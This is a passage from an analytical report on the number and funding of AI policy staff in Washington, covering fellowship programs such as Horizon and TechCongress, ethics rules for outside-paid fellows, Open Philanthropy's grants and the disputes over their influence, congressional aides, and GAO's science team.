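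The Act lets a "Federal agency" borrow an employee from a university, a state or local government, or certain other organizations. Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines the term to cover executive agencies, military departments and the courts. The definition also lists a few legislative-branch bodies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices.

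The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, can extend the Act to "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office seems too different from the Congressional Budget Office to qualify. A nonprofit could therefore use the Act to lend someone to the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, but probably not to lend Max Katz to Senator Heinrich.

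A nonprofit can place fellows in agencies under the Act only if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires the agency that wants the fellow to certify that the nonprofit meets this test. The fellow, the agency and the nonprofit then sign a written agreement. An assignment can last up to two years, which is also Horizon's maximum, and can be extended by up to two more. Either organization can end it early.

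The regulations also require the borrowed person to have worked for at least 90 days in a career position at the lending organization. If a fellowship starts paying a full-time salary only when the placement begins, a new fellow would not meet this condition through that job alone. Horizon could work with another employer, or the agency could appoint the fellow under a different authority. Some outside-paid fellows in agencies may therefore not be there under the 1970 Act.

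The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows a House office to accept a fellow paid by someone else if the program mainly educates the fellow and does not give special interests an undue advantage. The office should not assign work that benefits the sponsor. In the manual's example, a pharmaceutical company's scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee on her usual salary if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

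This test is harder to apply to Horizon, which sells no product, and critics are more concerned about what its donors want. An office could reasonably decide that an AI bill doesn't benefit Horizon, and a critic could still object that one of its donors supports the bill.

A fellow paid from outside the House is not a House employee and may not carry a House business card. The manual says such fellows must follow the same conduct rules as employees, but that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ. It recommends that offices get a promise of good conduct from them instead.

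The Senate's rules are stricter. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone from outside the government who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must also report who pays the person and how much, using the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). The form is due within a week after the fellow has worked more than four weeks, then every quarter, and again when the fellow leaves. The Senate makes the reports public.

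A researcher could use these quarterly reports to count each sponsor's fellows in the Senate without relying on the sponsor's own publicity. The House has had no equivalent. In *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members, POGO and five other groups complained that the House did not require fellows or their supervisors to disclose who paid the fellows. Under the 2022 manual, a sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing, but the manual's guidance on fellows does not call for a public report.

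### Which programs have grown

By January 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). This was its largest class so far, more than double the 15 people in its first class four years earlier. Horizon said a shortage of its own staff, rather than a lack of money or candidates, was holding back further growth.

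The same advertisement says the fellowship has helped "100+" experts into policy roles. It doesn't explain the difference from 80, but the higher figure may include the 35 people still in training.

A count of Horizon's fellows should leave out people hired with help from its other programs, because they are already in their employers' headcounts. Horizon's Career Accelerator gives part-time training, mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to work in AI policy, and more than 60 people took part in its first two groups. Horizon has also supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting, and credits these services with "many dozens" of job moves.

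TechCongress has grown much less, if at all. It placed 65 fellows in its first five or six years and had reached 130 by December 2025, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. If it reached 65 by the end of 2020, it placed about 13 a year both before and after. If it took until the end of 2021, the average rose from about 11 a year to 16. Any growth was therefore modest, and the latest classes suggest that it has stopped. TechCongress had 14 fellows in 2025. It wanted 20 for 2026, but 16 arrived, and Khan counted 15 in congressional offices.

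The range of subjects has also widened. In its early years TechCongress sought people with science or engineering backgrounds. It later accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers, and for 2026 it invited experts in climate, digital public services, space and criminal justice. For 2027 it is focusing on energy and climate, government reform, and science funding and research. Some of these fellows will still work on AI, since it comes up in almost every field, but the number of AI specialists could fall even if the class size stays the same.

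AAAS responded more directly to the interest in AI after ChatGPT by adding a "rapid response" group of AI fellowships in Congress to its long-established fellowships for scientists. A 2023 forum post, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, described these fellowships as lasting 10 to 12 months, like those at TechCongress. They give Congress extra help quickly, but that help ends within a year unless AAAS recruits another group or the offices hire the fellows.

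The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, whose fellows, unlike Horizon's, join the civil service for their term. The program has shrunk. Its 2021 class had 34 members (Di Frances, *Passion and Purpose*, 2020), and the next had 25, at 14 agencies (GSA, 2022). In 2026, 17 fellows started one-year assignments at ten agencies (Nextgov, *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*, 2026).

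The first 2024 class of Presidential Innovation Fellows had 21 members, and GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* announced plans for a second that year to work on AI. The 2024 total was therefore higher than 21, which widens the gap with the 17 fellows of 2026.

The 2026 class also followed large losses of technical staff. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy, which had employed dozens of designers, engineers and other specialists. The 17 fellows in the new class serve one-year terms and do not make up for those losses. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026) connected the class with a broader government effort to hire technologists, so federal technical staffing may recover through other hiring. Most Presidential Innovation Fellows help agencies develop technology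 projects, so probably few of them belong in a count of AI policy staff.

### How many fellows are in post at once

The number of fellows working at one time is roughly the number who start each year multiplied by their average stay in years. If Horizon kept placing 35 people a year and they stayed for 18 months on average, it would eventually have about 52 fellows working at one time.

Horizon had not reached that level in the autumn of 2026, because its earlier classes were smaller. It had placed 80 fellows by January 2026, including 15 in 2022, which leaves an average of about 22 for each of the next three classes. Assuming all 35 new fellows started in the summer, Horizon had between 35 people at work, if nobody from 2025 renewed, and about 57, if everyone did. The true number is probably in the 40s, though six-month junior terms would lower it.

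Not all of the fellows work on AI. Ten of the 15 did in 2022, and the same share today would be 23 to 38 fellows. This is a rough guess, since the mix could easily have changed in four years.

| Program | Latest class | Length of stay | In post, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | 35 | 6 to 24 months | 35 to 57, perhaps 23 to 38 of them on AI |
| TechCongress | 15 | About a year | About 15, on many technology subjects |
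| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 17 | 1 year | 17, mostly outside AI policy |

Horizon and TechCongress together therefore had roughly 50 to 72 fellows in post. They have placed about 255 in total, three to five times as many. The table excludes Horizon's rapid response fellows and any AAAS fellows, so the real number of technology fellows in Washington is higher.

Horizon has placed far fewer people in Congress than TechCongress, even though it now takes on more than twice as many fellows each year. The Washington Examiner, apparently writing in late 2025, counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones since the program began. Those fifteen would be less than a fifth of the fellows Horizon had placed by the following January. By then, TechCongress had sent 130 people to Congress.

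### Who stays after the fellowship

Conversion is a fellow's move into a permanent job after the fellowship. By December 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows, or about 27 percent, had become full-time congressional staff. The total number of fellows is slightly uncertain because TechCongress reported 123 in mid-2025 and no new class started between then and December. With 123 fellows, the rate would be 28 percent.

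Five of the 14 members of the 2025 class (36 percent) got congressional jobs, compared with 30 of 116 (26 percent) in earlier classes. This may mean that offices want technical staff more than they used to, but in a class this small, a single hire changes the rate by seven percentage points.

The 35 alumni whom TechCongress described as "serving as staffers" probably include some who have since left Congress. TechCongress reached that total by adding the five new hires to the 30 fellows who, it had written earlier in 2025, "have converted" to such jobs.

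Horizon reports much higher rates. In its call for the 2026 class, it claimed that 100 percent of its alumni had gone on to full-time policy or public service jobs, or to graduate programs. In the 2027 call, it put the share in full-time policy and government roles at over 90 percent. The figure may be lower because some recent alumni left the field, or because Horizon stopped counting graduate students.

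Conversion rates depend on which outcomes a fellowship counts, so they don't show that Horizon is three times as good as TechCongress at keeping people in public service. Suppose that ten fellows finish a year in Congress. Three become congressional staff, two join agencies, three go to think tanks, one starts a doctorate and one returns to a software company. TechCongress's measure would count only the three congressional staff, for a conversion rate of 30 percent. Counting every policy or government job would raise the rate to 80 percent, and adding graduate school would raise it to 90 percent.

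The programs also place fellows in different types of institutions. Every TechCongress fellow spends the year in Congress, where a permanent job with the host counts as a conversion. Many Horizon fellows work at think tanks or agencies. If one of them stays on at a think tank, the move counts as a success under Horizon's definition but would not under TechCongress's. A fair comparison would require knowing what type of employer every former fellow worked for at a fixed point, such as two years after finishing.

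Converting fellows to permanent staff also adds less to the size of the workforce than it seems to. During the fellowship, the office has an extra person because someone else pays for the fellow. When the office hires the fellow permanently, it often has to use a staff position that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, so Congress gains technical knowledge but not necessarily another employee.

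The new staff also work on subjects other than AI. Of the five fellows TechCongress announced as permanent hires in 2025, only two had AI named in their portfolios. Connor Sandagata, in Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, took on AI, export controls and data center permits. Ilona Bodnar, on the Senate's homeland security committee, covered AI, quantum technology, cybersecurity and government purchasing. Dhruv Kathuria went to Representative Jan Schakowsky's office, where his subjects included emerging technologies, labor, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications.

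## Who funds the new staff, and whether funders steer their work

A donor usually pays a congressional fellow's salary until the office hires the fellow permanently and taxpayers take over. In AI policy, the donors have very often been Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, which is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Counting the staff of Open Philanthropy's grantees would be a fair way to count the people working on that risk if its grants determine what they work on, but otherwise the count could be badly wrong.

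### Horizon's donors

The fellowship that Horizon now runs began with $2,869,940 that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2022 for that year's 15 fellows. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts and other program costs. The Washington Examiner called it Horizon's seed funding, but it does not seem to have passed through Horizon. The new nonprofit's 2022 revenue was $11,937,990, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of its tax returns. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on donors' filings, lists two grants that add up to exactly that sum: $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

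Grantable and the Examiner both date the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022. Adding a "2023 grant" to Horizon's 2022 revenue would count the same money twice.

| Year | Horizon's revenue | Horizon's spending | Largest donors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | Good Ventures, $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | Named donors account for only $140,000 |
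| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | National Philanthropic Trust, $7.5 million; Vanguard Charitable, $3.4 million |

Good Ventures therefore supplied about 40 percent of Horizon's revenue over the three years. The sources of the rest are much harder to identify. More than 80 percent of Horizon's 2024 revenue came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. These are accounts that let people give money to a charity now and recommend later where it should go. Tax filings list the account's manager but not the donor, so the original donors could be Moskovitz and Tuna or people who disagree with them about AI.

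Grantable also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. This figure can't be right as it stands, because the two grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations already account for all of Horizon's revenue that year. It also exceeds Horizon's revenue for 2023. The foundation may have paid the money over several years, or the entry may be an error.

Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum. It has quite a few donors, but many are small. In 2023, the Chronicle of Philanthropy named two supporters besides Open Philanthropy: the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, which gave $25,000 over two years. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

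Horizon's savings may protect it from donor influence more than the number of its donors does. It held $20 million at the end of 2024, nearly four years of spending at that year's rate, so it could afford to turn down a donor who wanted something in return. According to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), it accepts no corporate or government funding. The tax data end in 2024, so they don't show who paid for the 35 fellows of 2026.

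Horizon also funds other fellowship programs. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for AAAS. These grants may pay for placements or training that those groups arrange. Open Philanthropy wrote in its call for the 2023 class that an "institutional partner" would train the program's congressional fellows in Washington for three weeks. That partner sounds like TechCongress. If so, some fellows may appear in both programs' totals.

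### Grants to think tanks

Open Philanthropy has spent far more on think tanks than on fellows. CSET alone received $97 million in two grants, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. That is more than three times Horizon's revenue for 2022 to 2024. Longterm Wiki's copies of the grantmaker's database include two of the later grants, *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

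| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Not stated | Politico |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Not stated | Politico |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI | Politico |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
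| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI for dangerous capabilities | Longterm Wiki |
| IAPS | 2025 | $11.5 million over two years | General support | Longterm Wiki |

The five gifts to RAND total $34 million. Open Philanthropy left $24 million of this to the discretion of Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. A donor has little need to give instructions when it picks a leader with similar concerns, and Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well. He had been CSET's founding director and also sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. In September 2023 he became one of five members of the AI company Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though RAND said he had no financial interest in the company.

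Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to IAPS was about three times as large as its two earlier grants to the think tank combined. IAPS probably depends on Open Philanthropy much more than RAND does. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also received several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, and Politico reported that one of them, in 2020, was specifically for the researcher Paul Scharre. He later argued for licensing advanced AI.

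The think tanks deny that donors affect their conclusions. CSET told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. CNAS said it took no institutional positions. Even if all three statements are true, the grants could still change what Washington reads, because a think tank with $97 million for emerging technology will publish more about it than one without that money.

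### The charge that a worried donor sets the agenda

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy funded more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, most of them through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then leading the Senate's work on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two important committees.

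Critics feared that a donor concerned with human extinction was in effect paying the people who would write AI law, and that Congress would neglect harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might pass one AI law and then lose interest, in which case time spent on extinction risk would come at the expense of other problems.

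RAND replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true, since donors can pay for more analysts, but it doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress, because donors can't give Congress more time. However, the critics did not show that any bill on privacy or bias had stalled because of a fellow.

Raji also argued that licensing would favor the big AI companies because few others could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's ties to two of those companies gave this argument more weight. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give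 any profit from his investment to charity. Open Philanthropy also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that it looked like "picking winners". Support for licensing is therefore hard to explain simply as a favor to both companies.

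Politico's most concrete example of influence involved a think tank researcher rather than a fellow. On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was unfinished. Open Philanthropy made its $5.5 million gift for AI research the same month, but Alstott must have started work on the proposal some time before. The gift probably rewarded views he and Matheny already held and helped them spread those views.

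By September 2026, the Trump administration had taken up the complaint and was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics of the administration called this a distraction from the public's own growing worries about AI.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest, including by drafting bills or advising lawmakers on matters where the funder might gain. He told Politico that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress and called this a conflict of interest.

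Stretton's rule is stricter than the House's, which mainly covers work that would benefit the sponsor. It would bar an organization that wants a particular AI law from sending an AI expert to work on AI. Applied to everyone, it would also exclude many fellows sponsored by scientific societies, since those societies have views on research funding. Calling Horizon's fellows industry staff is also an exaggeration, because Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker whose main donor had invested in an AI company, and only some of the fellows came from AI companies.

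David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure instead. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that used money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, to place foreign policy experts in Congress. Disclosure would be easier to apply evenly than a ban. But naming Horizon as the sponsor would not be enough, since its tax filings don't identify the donors who gave most of its 2024 money.

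### Company and investor money

Other critics worry about donors who stand to profit from policy. In *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, the watchdog Tech Transparency Project examined fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists placed in federal agencies. It counted at least 24, at the departments of Energy and Education and elsewhere. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a main supporter of the program through his company Schmidt Futures, and many of the fellows were in areas where he had investments. One worked on immigration and AI at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which apparently had contracts with a defense startup Schmidt had backed.

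For-profit companies can't lend staff to agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so Schmidt Futures needed a nonprofit as an intermediary with the government. Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors to the project. The former general counsel of the White House science office filed a whistleblower complaint about a similar arrangement there. The evidence of a financial interest is stronger for Schmidt than for Open Philanthropy, but the Tech Transparency Project did not show that he told any fellow what to do.

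The watchdog's list of people tied to Schmidt includes Lisa Einstein, who had held a Schmidt Futures fellowship and was also one of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows. Critics could therefore link her to either Schmidt or Moskovitz, which is a good reason to be careful with diagrams that infer influence from past funding.

Companies also try to influence Congress more directly, by lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Horizon spent $4.2 million in 2023. The comparison is rough because the companies lobbied on much more than AI, and because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists must request meetings.

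Zwetsloot, who had himself worked as a contractor for OpenAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows who had worked for AI companies did not necessarily support those companies, and that some were quite critical because of what they had seen there. A ban on former employees would remove a possible source of bias, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand the most advanced models.

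### Senator Banks and export controls

In 2025 the Washington Examiner asked the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, whether a Horizon fellow it had hosted had helped shape the GAIN AI Act. The office did not reply. The bill, which Banks introduced that August, would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports. During the fellow's time there, Banks's office had worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters that raised concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

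The fellow may well have worked on Banks's bill, since drafting bills is part of the job, but Banks could have introduced the same bill without the fellow. The Examiner noted that national security hawks also favor export controls, because they want to slow China's military use of AI. Showing that the fellow made a difference would require early drafts, or an aide's account of who proposed the idea and whether Banks already supported it.

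The newspaper also cited Horizon's published profiles of two other fellows. One had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both then received offers to stay in government, which suggests that their hosts valued the work. The second fellow's work is weak evidence of a donor's influence, since the bureau administers export controls and would want its staff to study them.

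### Selection, placement and direction

A funder could affect policy by influencing who becomes a fellow, which office takes the fellow, or what the fellow does there. The published evidence is best on who becomes a fellow. Open Philanthropy's call for the 2023 class, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, sought people with an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or with relevant experience or expertise. Politico found an August 2022 document that went further, saying the program would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained this language.

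Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Even without screening, the call for applicants would attract people who already worried about catastrophe and put off some who didn't. A survey comparing fellows with rejected applicants and other technologists could measure the effect, but none seems to be public. Some fellows disagree with the donor. The Examiner reported that several had published essays criticizing arguments about AI catastrophe or opposing heavy regulation.

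There is less evidence that funders choose the offices, since fellows and hosts choose each other. An AI specialist would naturally approach the senators who were writing AI bills, and those senators had the most use for a specialist. Politico's list of offices might have looked much the same even if the sponsor had no opinion about AI. Comparing Horizon's placements with TechCongress's in the Senate's public reports on outside-paid staff would help test this. Records of which offices Horizon recommended to each fellow would be better evidence.

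The most serious problem would be a funder directing the fellows' work, and no published evidence shows this at Horizon. Such evidence might be an email with instructions, a grant that required support for a bill, or a fellow who lost funding after taking the wrong position. Open Philanthropy once had some power to direct fellows, because those in the 2023 class needed its agreement to renew for a second term. Nobody has shown that it used this power to affect their work. Zwetsloot said Horizon rejects donors who want its fellowship to produce particular policy outcomes. In 2022, Horizon's board consisted of its two executives and one outsider.

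Heinrich's office told Politico that its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act. Politicians rarely admit that someone else writes their policy, so these statements prove little on their own. But another early fellow helped run a federal program that gave people free COVID tests and masks, and such varied tasks are hard to reconcile with central control.

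Donors probably have more influence over think tanks than over congressional offices. A senator's office will still exist if a fellowship ends, whereas a small think tank can close when its main donors leave, as the Center for AI Policy did. Funding is therefore a useful clue to what think tank staff study, but a much poorer guide to what fellows do in Congress.

Both supporters and critics told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network had grown largely because Washington had so few technical staff of its own. Zwetsloot agreed that fellowships were not a permanent solution. He said government offices needed their own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary.

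## AI expertise inside Congress and other parliaments

A member of Congress who wants to write an AI bill relies first on a personal aide, who usually handles several other subjects too. Committee aides know their field better and have more control over which bills advance. The legislative support agencies do nonpartisan research for Congress as a whole and employ many scientists, but these agencies can only advise.

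### How an AI bill takes shape

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They asked experts and the public for comments before formally introducing the bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) devotes its first part to the governance of frontier AI. The draft runs to nearly 270 pages, also covers cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research, international cooperation and catastrophic risks, and would override some state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

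Will Burns is responsible for AI in Obernolte's office. He also covers national security, foreign affairs, and other emerging technologies such as robotics and quantum computing, according to *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program of a course he attended that August at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Burns has degrees in international relations and medieval history and was previously the office's military aide. He got much of his AI experience by helping a bipartisan House task force, which Obernolte chaired, hold hearings and draft and negotiate its final report. By the summer of 2026 he was working on several bills for a national AI framework.

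An aide like Burns can't know all the technical details of such a bill, so he consults committee staff, the White House science office, federal agencies, academics and companies. The companies often know the most and also have the most to gain or lose. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), gave the example of Nvidia. It has many chip experts, but it also makes money from selling chips, which affects its view of export rules.

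In committee, the chair largely decides which bills get a vote, and the majority's staff work for the chair. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that covers commerce, but neither has a leadership role on the committee, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. They could write a detailed bill in their own offices and still not get it to a vote. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to leave committee, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

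Committees can also lose expertise when staff move to members' offices. Charlie Mlcek was an AI policy fellow with the majority staff of the same commerce subcommittee, then became a legislative assistant to Representative Bob Latta. He now leads that office's work on AI, commerce, manufacturing and trade.

Support agencies can help at any stage. The Congressional Research Service explains policy options, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also comments on draft laws. In 2023 and 2024, GAO advised eight committees and the staff of five members on 17 draft bills related to AI, according to its *Science and Technology* (2025). It answered one committee chair in less than 24 hours and advised another committee's staff for six months on several AI bills before the markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

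GAO keeps this kind of advice confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it commented on the Great American AI Act. But in June 2024 its experts joined a discussion of AI in health care with staff of Obernolte's task force, whose work the 2026 draft builds on.

### How many aides handle AI

We found no count of congressional aides who cover AI, whether from payroll data, staff directories or surveys. Payroll data would not help much, because titles such as "legislative assistant" don't show which subjects an aide covers. The House is developing what a member called a "first-of-its-kind legislative staff directory", according to FedScoop. If it lists each aide's subjects, counting the House aides who cover AI could become fairly easy.

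Two lists by Axios journalists give some idea of where such aides come from. *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023) named Sean Sweeney, an aide to Senator Mark Warner. He had led the consulting firm Accenture's dealings with government on AI and co-chaired an AI working group at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023) named Hallie Coyne, a former think tank researcher who helped Representative Rob Wittman write a bill to speed up the military's use of autonomous systems.

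The program for Stanford's 2026 course contains biographies of 24 congressional staff, and ten of them mention AI policy among their subjects. Only Joel Burke, who works for Senator Mike Rounds, has "AI" in his job title. Shinnola Alexander leads on AI for Representative Sara Jacobs, but also on energy, the environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. Sydney Hess supports Senator Mark Kelly's work on AI and also covers banking, immigration and space.

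The other 14 participants include a health aide, an energy adviser and the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee. Staff who attend an AI course are presumably more likely than their colleagues to work on AI, so the share among all congressional aides must be well below ten in 24. Burke works in the Senate, so the biographies are also consistent with the October 2026 report that apparently no House member directly employed an aide who worked only on AI.

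Even a complete list of aides with AI portfolios could overstate how much staff time goes to AI. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress assigned AI to one aide who spent a tenth of the week on it, the list would have 535 names, but their work would add up to fewer than 54 full-time equivalents. A useful survey would need to record how much time each aide spends on AI and what the aide did before 2022.

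### From the Office of Technology Assessment to GAO

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that studied only science and technology and lasted more than two decades. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of about a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. OTA answered some requests quickly, but other studies took much longer and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The requesting committee received the full report, and all members of Congress could read a summary.

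The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year. Congress closed it in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year at the time, or about $45 million in 2026 dollars.

GAO gradually took over some of this work. It began publishing technology assessments in 2002 and hired its first chief scientist in 2008. In January 2019, with support from Congress, it set up a new team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The original plan was modest: Nextgov's *GAO Will Pour $15 Million Into New Tech Assessment Office in 2020* (2019) reported that GAO wanted to go from 49 people to 70 by the end of 2019. The team soon grew far beyond that:

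| Date | Full-time staff on GAO's science team |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2019 | 49 |
| Fiscal year 2020 | 98 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 116 |
| July 2022 | 129 |
| End of fiscal year 2022 (September) | 136 |
| March 1, 2023 | 149 |
| End of fiscal year 2023 | 157 |
| End of fiscal year 2024 | 166 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 | 175 (projected) |

The team gained 117 people between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, but 87 of them had arrived by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Growth then slowed from an average of 29 people a year to 15.

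ChatGPT probably did not cause even the later growth. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, GAO (2022) said it expected the team to reach 165 people in 2023. The team had 157 at the end of fiscal year 2023 and passed 165 a year late. In March 2023, Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, asked Congress for enough money to expand the team to 200, and named AI as one of the technologies Congress needed to understand (Dodaro, 2023, *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request*). The team has apparently never come close to 200.

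Most of the team's work isn't about AI. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has published or started since 2019, and eight have "artificial intelligence" in the title. The others cover subjects such as fusion energy, vaccines, wind power and water in agriculture. If staff time followed the same proportions, AI would take up the equivalent of about 30 full-time staff out of 166.

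This estimate is rough because it ignores audits and informal advice. AI seems to take up a larger share of the advice. GAO gave technical help on AI at least 67 times in 2023 and 2024, while the science team gave a little over 90 consultations on all subjects in 2024. The team's job categories don't show how many people work on AI either. In March 2023 it had 64 science policy analysts, 23 mathematicians and data scientists, and four people in digital sciences. Any of them might have worked on AI, but some of the data scientists were in an Innovation Lab that builds software for GAO's own auditors, which is not policy work. GAO also has AI experts outside the science team, particularly in its information technology and cybersecurity team.

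The science team may have shrunk since 2024, though no later count was found. Its projected 175 staff depended on funding, and GAO's budget has been flat. GAO hired only 48 people in fiscal year 2025, excluding interns, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* says it will now mainly fill the most essential vacancies. Its 2027 budget request would leave the agency with 10.2 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal year 2024. If the science team shrank at the same rate, it would have about 149 people in 2027, the same number as in March 2023.

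In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would make a larger cut, reducing GAO's funding by about a quarter to $611.9 million, as Roll Call reported. The committee voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to give GAO more money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

Such a bill does not always become law. In 2025, MeriTalk reported Dodaro's warning that a similar proposed cut would force him to dismiss at least 2,200 people, or 63 percent of GAO's workforce, and would reverse the growth in scientific expertise that Congress had asked for. Congress kept GAO's 2026 appropriation at the previous year's $811.9 million.

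### Training the staff Congress already has

Training aides is the cheapest way to increase expertise, since they are already on the payroll. Hammond told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him with little more guidance than "my boss wants to do something on AI". He thought technical talent was scarce, especially among conservatives.

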